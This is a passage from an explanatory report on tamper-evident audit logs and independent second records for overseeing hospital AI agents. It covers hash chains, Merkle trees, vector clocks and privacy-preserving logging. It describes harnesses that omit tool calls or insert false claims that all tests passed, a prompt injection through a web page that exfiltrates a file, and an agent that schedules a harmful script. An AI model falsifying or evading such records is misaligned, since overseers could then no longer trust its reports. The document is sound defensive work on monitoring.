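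A shared secret is weaker, because anyone who can check a code can also forge one. Microsoft's *Audit Logging & Compliance*, a tutorial for its toolkit for governing agents, shows how to store a hash-chained log file with an HMAC code on each entry. The program that writes the file also holds the secret. Anyone who obtained the secret could rewrite the file and pass its built-in check, although the tutorial says agents need a "tamper-proof" log. The tutorial also suggests publishing a hash of the whole log for outside auditors, which would expose the rewriting.

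Schneier and Kelsey dealt with stolen keys by changing the key after every entry. The logging machine starts with a secret key, A₀, and shares it with a trusted machine elsewhere. It uses key Aⱼ to compute an authentication code for entry j, which also covers the hash chain up to that point. Then it computes the next key and erases the old one:

Aⱼ₊₁ = H("Increment Hash", Aⱼ)

An attacker who takes over after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501, but can't feasibly run the hash function backwards to recover the earlier keys and forge older entries. The trusted machine still has A₀, so it can compute every key and check every code.

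This method also reveals whether entries have been cut from the end of the log. An attacker who deletes the last 20 entries can't write valid replacements or a valid closing entry, because each requires the key for its position. But the trusted machine detects the deletion only when it next receives the log, and an attacker who arrives before a key is erased can still alter that key's entry.

Schneier and Kelsey designed the method for devices that are often offline, such as electronic wallets. They note that a machine with a fast and reliable connection can simply send each entry to the trusted machine as soon as the entry is written. A hospital normally has such a connection, so it should send entries immediately and use disposable keys to protect any not yet sent.

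### Publishing the latest hash

The insurer may not accept the hospital's trusted machine as neutral, so the hospital can regularly give its latest hash to an outside party. This is called anchoring. If the insurer received b805 at 11:00, it could later show that a log ending in 5d93 is not the one the hospital had at that time. The hash doesn't disclose the diagnosis or anything else in the entries.

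Anchoring exposes truncation of entries that the published hash covers. It also exposes forks, in which the hospital keeps two versions of its history and shows them to different people. Each version can be a valid chain. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, anchoring detected all ten forks, while a chain alone detected none.

The outside party could be the insurer, a timestamping authority, or the operator of a transparency log, which is a public list that anyone can check for changes. With any of these, the two sides must agree in advance on whom to trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a public blockchain to avoid the need for that agreement. They acknowledge that a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler when the two sides can agree. A hospital and an insurer already have a contract, so they could name a timestamping authority in it.

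The interval between anchors also matters, because someone who controls the log can still rewrite everything recorded since the last anchor. At one event per second, anchoring every 100 events leaves up to 100 seconds of entries exposed. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring at this interval would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Anchoring every ten events would raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95. These figures combine measured processing requirements with assumed prices, so actual costs could differ a lot.

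Publishing hashes protects the log only if somebody checks them. Crosby and Wallach stress in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) that whoever controls the logger can tamper freely with the entries a hash covers if they know nobody will examine it. The insurer would have to keep the hashes it receives and sometimes ask for proof that the current log agrees with them.

### Merkle trees

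Proving that a hash chain contains an old entry takes a lot of data, because an auditor has to work through all the later entries to check it against the latest hash. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach estimate that a hash chain might need 800 MB to prove that one entry is present. Their own design, based on a Merkle tree, needed 3 KB.

A Merkle tree hashes the entries, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. With eight entries, the hospital would prove that entry 3 is in the log like this:

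1. It gives the auditor entry 3 and three hashes: one for entry 4, one for entries 1–2 and one for entries 5–8.
2. The auditor hashes entry 3 and combines the result with the hash for entry 4. This gives the hash for entries 3–4.
3. Combining that with the hash for entries 1–2 gives the hash for entries 1–4.
4. Combining that with the hash for entries 5–8 gives the root.

If the result matches the published root, entry 3 is in the log exactly as shown. This inclusion proof needs one hash per level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Twenty levels hold 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, so a proof for a log of a million entries takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The hospital can also prove what it recorded about one patient without showing the auditor anyone else's entries.

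Crosby and Wallach's main contribution was an efficient way to prove that a later version of a log extends an earlier one. Suppose the log had three entries on Monday and has seven on Tuesday. The hospital supplies five hashes, which cover entries 1–2, 3, 4, 5–6 and 7. The auditor computes Monday's root from the first two hashes, treating the rest of the tree as empty, and Tuesday's root from all five. If both match the published roots, the hospital has only added entries since Monday.

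Their prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, with signatures taking up most of the work. At that rate, 10,000 entries, the daily output of an agent in Sharif's estimate, would take about six seconds to process. Speed is therefore not a good reason to leave out a Merkle tree.

### Several agents and several clocks

Four agents can't safely add to one hash chain without coordination. If two of them read the same latest hash and each add an entry, the chain splits, and an auditor can't tell this accident from a deliberate fork. The hospital can send all entries through one logging service that puts them in order, or give each agent its own chain and link the chains.

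Clocks on separate machines also differ. In job 208, the clerk's approval is timestamped 10:44:12 and the insurance agent's message 10:44:15. If different machines recorded these times and each clock may be off by two seconds, the approval came between 10:44:10 and 10:44:14, and the message between 10:44:13 and 10:44:17. These intervals overlap, so the times don't prove that the approval came first. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) recommends treating timestamps as intervals and relying on causal links when the intervals overlap. Here, the enforcement point could include the approval's hash in the entry for the message, which is possible only if the approval already exists.

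The computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined a way to order events without clocks, which *Lamport's Arrow of Time* (2026) summarises. One event happens before another if the same program did them in that order, if the first is sending a message and the second is receiving it, or if a series of such steps connects them. To track this order, each agent can keep a counter, add one to it for every event and attach the number to its messages. An agent that receives a number higher than its own raises its counter above that number.

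Suppose the coordinator's handoff is numbered 5 and the insurance agent's counter is at 2. The insurance agent records the receipt as 6 and its request to the insurer as 7. Meanwhile, the messaging agent texts a different patient and records that as 9. By number, the text comes after the request, although neither event affected the other. *Distributed Computing From First Principles* (2025) notes that Lamport's counters can't show that two events were independent.

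Vector clocks, which Fidge and Mattern invented separately in the late 1980s, remove the ambiguity. Each agent keeps a counter for every agent and passes all of them on with each message. In the order coordinator, insurance agent, messaging agent, the example becomes:

| Event | Vector clock |
|---|---|
| Coordinator hands over the request | (5, 0, 0) |
| Insurance agent receives it | (5, 3, 0) |
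| Insurance agent writes to the insurer | (5, 4, 0) |
| Messaging agent texts another patient | (0, 0, 9) |

One event happened before another if none of its numbers is higher and at least one is lower, so the handoff came before the request to the insurer. Neither the request nor the text came before the other, since each has a number higher than the other's. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) uses vector clocks to check rules against only the events an agent could have known about.

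The counters have to be attached to notes in shared memory as well as to messages. Otherwise the insurance agent could read a diagnosis from a note, and the record would show no connection to the agent that wrote the note.

These methods assume that every agent reports its counter honestly. *AEP* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a log for agents with different owners in which each agent numbers and signs its own entries. If an agent signs two different entries with the same number, the pair proves that it misbehaved. Schneier and Kelsey proposed another safeguard, in which two machines exchange their latest hashes and each writes the other's into its own log. If the hospital and the insurer did this, neither could rewrite its log without contradicting the other's.

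### Agent Flight Recorder and Audita

Bindschaedler and colleagues' Agent Flight Recorder combines most of these methods. A single writer component orders and numbers all of a recorder's events and can mark those that ran at the same time. When one agent acts for another, its log entry includes the hash of the event in the requesting agent's log that led to the action. The recorder collects events in batches, builds a Merkle tree for each batch, and links each tree's root to the previous one. It publishes the linked roots on a blockchain.

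The median event took 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes to record. These figures are totals, although the paper describes them as overhead. Plain logging in the same test took 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the protection and the more detailed format together added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Every hundredth event took much longer, about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder had to seal and sign a batch. Most of the tests used artificial events on one computer.

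The recorder's guarantees require at least one of three things: a blockchain that stays available and unchanged, verification keys and outside monitoring systems that no attacker has compromised, or a copy of the log on another machine. An operator could also delay publishing the roots, so somebody has to check that they arrive on time.

In *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), the sender signs every message between agents and lists the hashes of the earlier messages it is acting on. Recipients sign receipts. The system rejects commands that cite no earlier messages, and regularly seals the messages under a Merkle root. Several parties, such as the operator, the vendors and an insurer, can sign each root so that none of them can rewrite the record alone. If someone deletes a message after it is sealed, its hash remains, and the sealed record still shows who wrote it.

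In simulated robot accidents, Du and Chen added forged entries to Audita's record. Audita rejected them all, and its verdict did not change. When they used the same forgeries on a copy without signatures or seals, an innocent participant was blamed in all 450 tests. Audita also flagged every deletion in another 450 tests. A signed message takes 393 bytes, and the record of a complete incident takes 118 KB.

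Audita's guarantees assume that nobody steals a signing key and that agents influence each other only through the recorded messages. They also don't cover messages deleted before sealing. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside the recorded channel, Audita could no longer trace part of the responsibility. The hospital's shared memory would create the same gap unless every read and write went through Audita.

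The two designs also establish the order of events differently. A single writer is simpler, but it records the order in which events reached it, which may differ from the order in which they happened. Audita's citations record causes directly, but they depend on parent events being listed honestly and completely. If a language model chose what to cite, it might leave out the message that mattered. The hospital could use a single writer for its own four agents, have software rather than the model fill in the parent events, and exchange signed receipts with the insurer. Neither design establishes that an unaltered entry is true; that requires a second source of evidence.

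### Keeping copies

A published hash can prove that a log existed, but nobody can rebuild the log from it. Schneier and Kelsey say that preventing deletion requires a medium that nobody can overwrite, such as a write-once disk or paper. They mention Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose while tracking an intruder in the 1980s.

Modern storage services offer similar protection through retention locks, which prevent anyone, even an administrator, from deleting or overwriting a file before a set date. The hospital should choose that date carefully, because it may have to erase personal data. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits.

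The credentials that the enforcement point uses for logging should only allow it to add entries. An attacker who steals them could then fill the log with false entries, but couldn't read or delete the real ones. The agents should have no access to the log's storage.

Keeping copies of the record in two buildings protects it from a fire, but an administrator with access to both copies can still delete them. The hospital could have its IT department manage one copy and its compliance office or an outside company manage the other, with separate logins. It should also check how quickly the second copy updates, because if it lags by five minutes, destroying the first copy erases the last five minutes of evidence.

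### When logging fails

At some point the logging service will be unavailable while agents are working, and the enforcement point will have to let them continue or stop them. Schneier and Kelsey leave a similar choice to the designer. A high-security system might do nothing until the trusted machine confirms a new log, while other systems might carry on.

A failed anchor is less serious than a failed log. If the blockchain is unavailable, Agent Flight Recorder lets actions proceed and publishes the hashes later. This is reasonable for most actions, because the recorder still writes the entries and the delay only lengthens the period in which they could be tampered with. But if nothing can store an entry, the action may leave no evidence.

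For a routine query, such as the coordinator's search for a free appointment, stopping does more harm than a missing entry, because it would halt every booking at the hospital to protect a record that an investigator would rarely need. The enforcement point can save these entries locally and send them once the logging service returns. It should limit how many entries it saves and stop the agents when it reaches that limit. Otherwise, an attacker could disable the logging service and use the agents for hours without leaving a lasting record.

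An irreversible disclosure, such as the message to the insurer, should wait for confirmation that its log entry has been stored. The patient may get her confirmation of cover an hour late, but a delay is easier to put right than a leak. Opening a patient's file should wait too, because reading sensitive data is also consequential.

The number of confirmations required affects how often the agents have to wait. Suppose each copy of the log is unavailable 0.1% of the time. If a disclosure needs confirmation from both of two copies, the agents will be unable to send it for about 17 hours a year. If it needs confirmation from any two of three copies, the time falls to less than two minutes, provided the copies fail independently. A network fault that cuts off all three at once would make the real figure higher.

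Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. If an emergency doctor at another hospital needs to know a patient's allergies, a clinician should be able to release them during an outage. The clinician can phone the doctor, write down what they disclosed and why, and add it to the log when the service returns.

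## Checking the record against a second, independent one

When the logging service confirms that it has stored an entry, the hospital knows that the entry exists, but not that it is true. The harness usually writes the log, so a bug or a deliberate change in the harness can make an entry false or leave it out. Hash chains and signatures then protect the false version.

Zhao and colleagues prove that adding signatures can't solve this. In one version of a day at the hospital, the insurance agent sends three messages, each with a clerk's approval. In another, it sends the same three and a fourth that nobody approved, and the harness leaves the fourth out of its log. The log is identical in both versions and every signature is valid, so an auditor who reads only that log can't conclude that a clerk approved every message. The auditor needs a second record of the same events, kept by a component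 that the harness doesn't control and that would record any fourth message. To disprove the claim that a clerk approved every message, the auditor needs only one message that has no approval in a complete log of approvals.

### What existing harnesses record

Dai and colleagues searched the source code of 16 agent frameworks, most of them for programming, and found no record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three frameworks kept an append-only audit log, but the framework itself wrote it. The other 13 had no such log. The researchers had a language model read the code and required it to quote a line for each verdict. A model from another company also found no checkable record in any of the 16, although no person rechecked this result. The search left out Claude Code because its source isn't public.

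The researchers then gave Aider, a programming harness, a hash chain over its own log and made it falsify the log. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a statement the model never wrote, saying that every test had passed. As expected, the hash chain verified on all 28 runs.

A fault in SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, is more worrying because it left tool calls out of the logs without anyone tampering with the harness. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. With GPT-5.5 as the model, the logs of 19 of 28 runs lacked some tool calls. Of 412 calls, 37 (9%) were missing: 21 had arrived together with other calls, 14 contained a setting that SWE-agent doesn't accept, and 2 remain unexplained.

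SWE-agent never carried out the calls it rejected, so these logs omitted attempted actions but no effects. An investigator may still need to see the attempts, as with the insurance agent's blocked first message. How often the logs were misleading also depended on the model. In a count that missed a few of the gaps, SWE-agent's logs were misleading in 15 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 and 4 of 28 with Claude Sonnet 5. A hospital could therefore create gaps in its log just by switching models. The other four harnesses in the study produced only 2 misleading logs between them.

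### Whether a careful reader would notice

To find out how much a reader can learn from a log, Dai and colleagues ran five harnesses on 14 short programming tasks. Three models then read the logs, together with the output of a failing test and the final changes to the code. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly named the fault that the agent was working on in 91% of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74%. With only the final code, none of them exceeded 17%. The logs helped, but Claude still named the fault in 64% of runs without them, using only the failing test and the code changes, neither of which the harness had written.

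The readers did much worse at noticing false records. The researchers took 115 logs and removed, changed or added one entry in each. They refined these alterations until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both copies side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The readers then judged one copy at a time.

| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Clean logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
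| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations but raised by far the most false alarms. At these rates, if someone altered 10 of the hospital's 1,000 logs, Claude would flag about 5 of them along with 52 clean logs, and Gemini would flag 8 or 9 along with 413 clean logs.

Omissions were especially hard to notice. When asked directly whether Aider's logs were faithful, Claude doubted 7 of the 14 that lacked a reply and 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek doubted 8 of the 14 incomplete logs and 11 of 14 faithful ones, so neither model could tell the two kinds apart. Claude doubted all 14 logs with the invented test result. But when the researchers asked it only to describe what had happened, it quoted the invented result as the agent's own report every time.

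The models also overestimated how much of their evidence rested on more than the agent's own words. They labelled 87% to 96% of the passages they cited this way, but only 41% to 69% qualified under a mechanical check. Stronger models may notice more alterations, but if a harness leaves out an entry and nothing else in the log refers to it, no reader can detect the omission from the log alone.

### Building and comparing a second record

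A harness can write false entries in its log, but it still has to call the model, and its actions still have effects. Dai and colleagues' method records those calls and effects from outside the harness.

1. A proxy sits between the harness and the model and logs every request and every reply.
2. Separate software logs the effects. In the study, it recorded every file that changed and every program that started, along with its exit code, a number that shows whether the program succeeded.
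3. The network lets the harness reach the model only through the proxy, and the harness has no permission to write to the second record.
4. A program splits the harness's log into units, such as a piece of model text, the contents of a tool call, or a tool's output.
5. It looks for each unit of the model traffic in the harness's log. If one is missing, the harness omitted it.
6. It looks for each unit of the harness's log in the second record. If one has no counterpart, the harness invented or changed it.
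7. It sets aside differences with a legitimate cause, such as status messages that the harness never sends to the model. These exceptions depend on where a unit appears and not on its wording, because an attacker could copy the wording.

Financial auditors also compare accounts in both directions, to confirm that recorded transactions took place and that no transactions are missing from the record. The software has about 230 lines, plus 15 to 26 lines for each log format and a short list of exceptions.

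The comparison uses no language model. When the researchers instead gave the second record to the model readers, the readers named the fault in almost the same share of the original runs as before. On the GPT-5.5 runs, Claude's share fell by six percentage points.

### How well the comparison worked

The comparison caught the false entry or omission in all 28 Aider runs. The table shows the harder tests, which used one unfamiliar log at a time.

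| Test | Alterations found | Clean logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5, two more harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |
| DeepSeek V4, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |

The GPT-5.5 tests are the best evidence, because the researchers fixed the rules and exceptions before any of those logs existed. The rules were strict enough to catch mismatched records. When the researchers compared clean logs from the first and third tests with the second record of an unrelated run, the program flagged every one. In the second test, though, 5 of the 52 detections count only because the researchers later corrected how their scoring script read one harness's database.

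The single false alarm in the DeepSeek test is less reassuring because the researchers added exceptions after seeing the results, mostly for the last tool output of a run. With only the exceptions they had named in advance, the program flagged 37 of the 115 clean logs. A hospital would probably need to make similar adjustments for a new log format. Even with no false alarms in 140 clean logs, the true rate could be nearly 3%, which is more than 50 false alarms a day at a hospital that makes 2,000 bookings a day.

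The program also reported missing content in 21 of those 140 clean logs. The table doesn't count these reports as false alarms because the differences were real. SWE-agent had dropped tool calls in 15 of the logs, and the harness Cline had shortened long files in 6. The hospital would therefore need someone to sort harmless differences from serious ones.

Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules and the second record and asked it to add 100 false entries that would pass. The 65 with new wording all failed, but the 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the log all passed because the program checked only whether that text had occurred. A stricter version, which limits how often the program can match log entries to the same genuine unit, caught all 50 attempts in a second round but also flagged 2 of 21 clean Cline logs. Repetition would be a serious weakness at the hospital if approvals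 didn't identify the message they cover, because a harness could copy a genuine "approved" entry and attach it to another message.

The second record takes few resources to run. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call. The study needed storage equal to 1.08 times the size of the original logs, including a full copy of them. It used 2.78 times because two harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the researchers kept each version. Privacy is the greater concern, since the proxy's log contains everything the agents read.

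### What the comparison misses

If a harness gives the model false information and also logs it, the model traffic will match the log. The researchers tested this by changing failed test results to passes before either the model or the log received them. The exit codes exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide, all of which a log of model traffic alone would have missed. They raised no alarm in 14 normal runs.

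The last tool output of a run may never go back to the model, so the second record may hold only its exit code. One of the two alterations missed in the main GPT-5.5 test was to such an output. An exit code can show that a program failed, but not which patient's details it returned. The comparison also doesn't check the prompts that the harness writes, so false text there would go undetected.

Someone who controls both records can change both, so the researchers retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls in the main GPT-5.5 test. Every copy matched the proxy's log exactly. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only 73% of calls. A hospital would have no such copies if it had told its provider not to keep patient data.

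All the tasks were programming jobs lasting at most seven minutes. Eight used small code projects built for the study with synthetic data, and six came from real open-source projects. The tests contained no private data and didn't examine shared memory or handoffs between agents. The results show that comparing two records works much better than reading one, but they don't give the error rates to expect from a booking system that runs for months.

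### Records with different owners

An older system, *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007), deals with operators who might alter their own records, in a network of computers whose owners don't trust each other. Each computer keeps a hash-chained log of its messages. When it sends a message, it attaches a signed hash that commits it to its log up to that point, and the recipient replies with a signed hash of its own. Neither can later drop the message from its log without contradicting the hash it signed.

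Other computers, called witnesses, then fetch the log and feed its inputs to a trusted copy of the software. If the outputs differ from those in the log, the computer being checked has misbehaved. To be sure of catching every fault that affects an honest computer, the system needs at least one honest member in each group of a computer and its witnesses.

This replay works only if the software always responds to the same inputs in the same way, and agents built on hosted language models usually don't. Du and Chen can replay an agent's run exactly only with fixed model weights, deterministic model servers and a repeatable environment. The hospital and the insurer could exchange signed hashes without any of this, and they could check a log against written rules instead of replaying it, an option Haeberlen and colleagues note. Skipping the replay would also save a lot of computing. With two witnesses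 per file server, each server could handle only about a third as many requests, because the servers had to repeat one another's work.

*PeerReview* can't verify information from outside the network. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Likewise, if the hospital's and the insurer's logs matched, that would prove that a message mentioned depression, but not that the patient has it.

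*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that every service an agent contacts sign a receipt for what it observed. The service would encrypt the receipt so that only the agent's owner could read it, then publish it in a transparency log. A signed receipt from the insurer would be strong evidence of what the hospital disclosed, because a compromised agent couldn't forge it. But the log would not cover an agent's interactions with a service that issues no receipts.

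### Watching from the operating system

A second record can also come from the operating system's kernel, the core that starts programs and opens files and network connections. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a Linux feature called eBPF to run small monitoring programs there. It also reads the agent's traffic with the model at the point where the encryption library handles it unencrypted. This monitoring can reveal actions that a harness's log leaves out. For example, the log may show only that an agent ran a script, even though the script then started several other programs. *Agent-Warden* (2026) also addresses this problem.

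AgentSight connects a model's reply to later events by tracking which program started which, looking for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply, and matching details such as file names. In one test, a web page tricked an agent into sending a system file to an outside server. AgentSight captured the whole sequence, and a second model identified it as an attack. Monitoring slowed three programming tasks by 2.9% on average.

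The links break if the effect comes later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes a harmful script and schedules it to run every hour. The operating system's scheduler starts the script, so AgentSight doesn't connect it to the agent. The AgentLoupe system labels the file when the agent writes it, and passes the label to any program that later opens the file. It traced this attack to the original request, and slowed tasks by 4.5% to 8%. Bao and colleagues tested only two such cases and haven't measured how often the labels are wrong.

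Labels on files would help less with the hospital's shared memory, because a database usually keeps many notes in one file and the label couldn't show which note an agent had read. Neither study compares its record with the harness's own log, but a kernel monitor could supply the record of effects in Dai and colleagues' method. The monitor should run under an administrator account that the harness can't use, so that the harness can't switch it off.

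### Where the second record would sit at the hospital

The hospital's agents mostly act by calling services, so those services can write much of the second record. Zhao and colleagues recommend naming a second writer for each type of consequential action. For the booking job, the writers could be:

| Action | Second writer | What a comparison could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Model requests and replies, including handoffs | Proxy run by the compliance office | Missing tool calls, or a handoff that changed on the way |
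| Opening a patient's file | Patient database | Files that an agent opened without a log entry |
| Reading or writing a shared note | The database that stores the notes | The route by which a diagnosis reached another agent |
| Approving a message | Authorisation server | Approvals that no clerk gave |
| Writing to the insurer | Outgoing gateway, with a signed receipt from the insurer | Blocked, extra or altered messages |
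| Texting the patient | Text-message service | Texts in the log that nobody sent |

The proxy would record both ends of each handoff, since the text leaves the coordinator's model as a reply and reaches the insurance agent's model as part of a request. If the diagnosis was passed this way, the hospital could see which agent received it first without relying on the harness. The services' logs can also contain more information than exit codes. The patient database, for instance, can record which fields it returned, even if the result never went back to a model.

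The gateway could be the enforcement point that already checks messages to the insurer. Its log counts as a second, independent record only if the gateway runs as a separate service. If the gateway is part of the harness's program, one fault could corrupt both records.

In the ten-action example, the harness's log lacked the blocked message and the clerk's approval. The gateway recorded the block and the authorisation server recorded the approval, so comparing their records with the log would reveal both omissions. The hospital could then calculate what share of the actions its log covered.

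A mismatch between the two records doesn't always reveal its cause. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a valid, signed log contains three emails from an agent's account, while the mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Giving each agent its own identity, which no person can log in with, rules out the last explanation.

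For most services, the second record needs only the job number, the agent's identity, the time, the recipient or file, and a hash of the contents. Without the job number, the program might match one patient's message to another patient's log entry.

The hospital can test the comparison on runs with mock services before it uses real patient data. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) also takes a snapshot of the environment before and after each such run, as further evidence that the agents can't manipulate. The hospital should then compare the records daily rather than wait for a complaint. A new model or a software update can open a gap like SWE-agent's without causing a visible error. If nobody notices the gap until a patient complains months later, the services may already have deleted the logs needed to fill it.

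## Keeping logs that themselves contain private data

To prove that the insurance agent sent a diagnosis to the insurer, the hospital has to keep a copy of the message, including the diagnosis. The diagnosis can then leak from the audit record too, which is why El Yagoubi and colleagues count logs among their seven leak channels. The proxy's log is the greatest risk because it holds everything the agents read.

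Keeping log entries permanently is also a problem. Ojewale and colleagues want audit trail entries to be read-only or tamper-evident. But patients can sometimes require a hospital to delete data about them, and the hospital shouldn't keep a diagnosis longer than necessary.

In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, recommends logging the information that agents process, the sources they consult, and the inputs and outputs of each service. It also warns that these logs can lead to excessive surveillance of the employees who use the agents, that people with access to the logs may breach confidentiality, and that companies may reuse them for other purposes, such as tuning models.

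### Limiting what the log contains and who can read it

The log can store references instead of contents. When the records agent opens a file, the entry can name the fields the agent read and the version of the file. This makes it harder to establish what the agent saw, because the patient database must still have that version. References also don't work for text the agents wrote, such as the message to the insurer, unless the hospital keeps that text somewhere else.

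Software can also redact private data before writing an entry. This suits data that no investigator will need, such as a password that someone pasted into a note. But if the stored message is reduced to "the patient has a history of [removed]", an auditor can't tell which condition the hospital disclosed, or whether it was this patient's. Software that matches fixed patterns will also miss a reworded diagnosis. And if the harness and the proxy redact differently, a comparison of their records will raise false alarms. To avoid this, both can compute a code from the full text before redacting it.

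Encryption keeps the full text but limits who can read it. If each job or patient has a separate key, an investigator can open the messages from job 208 without seeing the rest. Separate keys also make questions about many patients harder to answer, because somebody would have to decrypt and search thousands of messages to find out, for example, whether other diagnoses went to the same insurer.

The hospital can store metadata (such as times, agents and decisions) separately from the payload (the contents of messages and tool calls). Many checks need only the metadata, but an auditor who sees nothing else can't tell whether a label is correct. The message to the insurer is labeled "unclassified free text", and only the payload shows that it included a diagnosis. Metadata can be sensitive too. The handoff entry for job 208 lists "psychiatric notes" among its data classes, so anyone who can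 connect the entry to the patient learns that she has seen a psychiatrist. It would be better to put only "restricted" in the metadata and keep the exact class with the payload.

A model that serves several departments can accumulate prompts about all their patients in one log. The AEPD advises that such a component record only the origin and type of each request, and that the contents go into a separate log for each purpose. If the hospital followed this advice, it would tell the model provider to keep no prompts, so auditors couldn't check the proxy's log against the provider's copies.

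The hospital should restrict access to the payloads and log each time someone reads one, with the reader's name and reason. This second log doesn't need to contain patient data, and somebody other than the readers should review it. But because fewer people can browse the messages, the hospital is less likely to notice when agents at several clinics are making the same mistake.

The hospital can require two people to open the most sensitive extracts. It can split a key K into two random-looking parts, K₁ and K₂, so that K = K₁ ⊕ K₂, where ⊕ combines the parts bit by bit. Neither part alone reveals anything about K. The AEPD suggests that two people verify automated processes that greatly affect people's rights, and the same precaution makes sense here. But if a leak is under way at 3 a.m. and only one keyholder is awake, nobody can find out what the agents are sending until the other is reached.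 An emergency procedure could let one person open the messages and have a second review the access in the morning.

### Why a hash may hide very little

Replacing contents with hashes, as Sharif's format does, may not hide them, because anyone can hash guesses until one matches. A nine-digit identity number has only 10⁹ possible values, and a computer that tries ten million a second, a modest rate, can test them all in 100 seconds. If the hidden value is one of ten visit types, ten guesses are enough.

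A salt is a random value that the software hashes together with the number. A keyed hash, such as HMAC, uses a secret key. The protection depends on where the hospital keeps the salt or key.

| Method | Work to recover an identity number | Linking one patient's entries |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hash | A billion guesses at most, and the results work for every entry | Anyone can do it |
| Salt stored in the log | A billion guesses at most for each entry | Possible after guessing the number |
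| Long random salt stored elsewhere | Infeasible without the salt | Requires the salts |
| Keyed hash, key stored elsewhere | Infeasible without the key | Anyone can do it, without learning the number |

With a million salted entries, the same computer would need up to three years to recover every number, but only 100 seconds to recover a chosen one. A salt stored in the log therefore protects much better against bulk attacks than against someone curious about one patient.

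A keyed hash suits patient numbers because an investigator can find all of a patient's entries without seeing the number itself. The hospital should store the key outside the log and can change it each year so outsiders can't follow a patient from one year to the next. Anyone with the key can still hash a billion possible numbers and look for a match, so the hospital must treat the hashes as personal data. Message contents are safer if each message is hashed with its own secret salt. This hides whether two messages were identical, which auditors rarely need to know.

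The same weakness affects Merkle trees. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the hospital gives the auditor the hash of entry 4, which may concern another patient. If most of entry 4 is predictable, the auditor could guess the rest. The software should therefore add a different secret random value to each entry before hashing it.

In the May 2026 version of their draft, Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that registering even an unguessable hash in a public log shows that an interaction took place at that time. The trace number and delegation chain that travel with a request can also reveal to an outside company who took part in a job and roughly how large the job was. They suggest using a different identifier for each service and replacing the chain with a code that only the sender can look up. The insurer then couldn't trace a request back to the clerk without the hospital's help.

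### Deleting data by destroying a key

If the hospital simply deletes an old message from a hash chain that covers its text, an auditor can no longer verify the chain. Encrypting the message first avoids this:

1. The logging service creates a random key K for job 208 and stores it in a separate key service.
2. It encrypts the message m, which gives the ciphertext c = Enc(K, m).
3. It adds the hash of the ciphertext to the chain: hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ metadataᵢ ‖ H(c)).
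4. When the hospital no longer needs the message, the key service destroys every copy of K, and the logging service records the destruction in a new entry.
5. An auditor can still hash the ciphertext and verify the chain, but nobody can read the message.

The hash chain must cover the ciphertext, not the original text. If it included H(m), the hash of the original message, someone could test guesses about the message even after the key was destroyed.

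One key per job makes it easy to delete old jobs together, while one key per patient makes it easier to carry out a patient's request. The hospital can get both benefits by computing each message's key from a patient key and a job key, for instance as HMAC(K_patient, K_job). Destroying either the patient key or the job key then makes the message unreadable, provided nobody has saved the combined key.

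This method can fail if a readable copy of the diagnosis remains in the agents' shared memory or an investigator's notes, or if a backup of the keys survives. If the hospital has built a search index over the log, the index may contain embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. As Lahjouji and Colaco note, attackers can sometimes reconstruct the text from its embedding, so the hospital must delete the index entries as well.

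Destroying keys also lets a dishonest administrator remove evidence while the chain still verifies. Two people should therefore approve any deletion outside the normal schedule, after checking that the message isn't needed for an inquiry. The record of the deletion should name both approvers and give the reason.

It isn't settled whether regulators will always accept key destruction as erasure, a term the EU's GDPR doesn't define. In 2018 guidance on blockchains, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, said that making encrypted data inaccessible has nearly the same effect as erasure, but it did not treat the two as identical. According to Europrivacy, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, has adopted final guidelines on blockchains. These concern a harder case than the hospital's, because participants in a public blockchain usually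 can't remove old data.

The hospital can mostly avoid the question by deleting the ciphertext along with the key. It can still verify the chain, because the entry contains H(c), and loses only the ability to check the ciphertext itself. Destroying the key is then necessary only for copies that nobody can delete yet, such as those on write-once storage. The metadata remains personal data and needs its own deletion date.

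### Showing an auditor only part of the record

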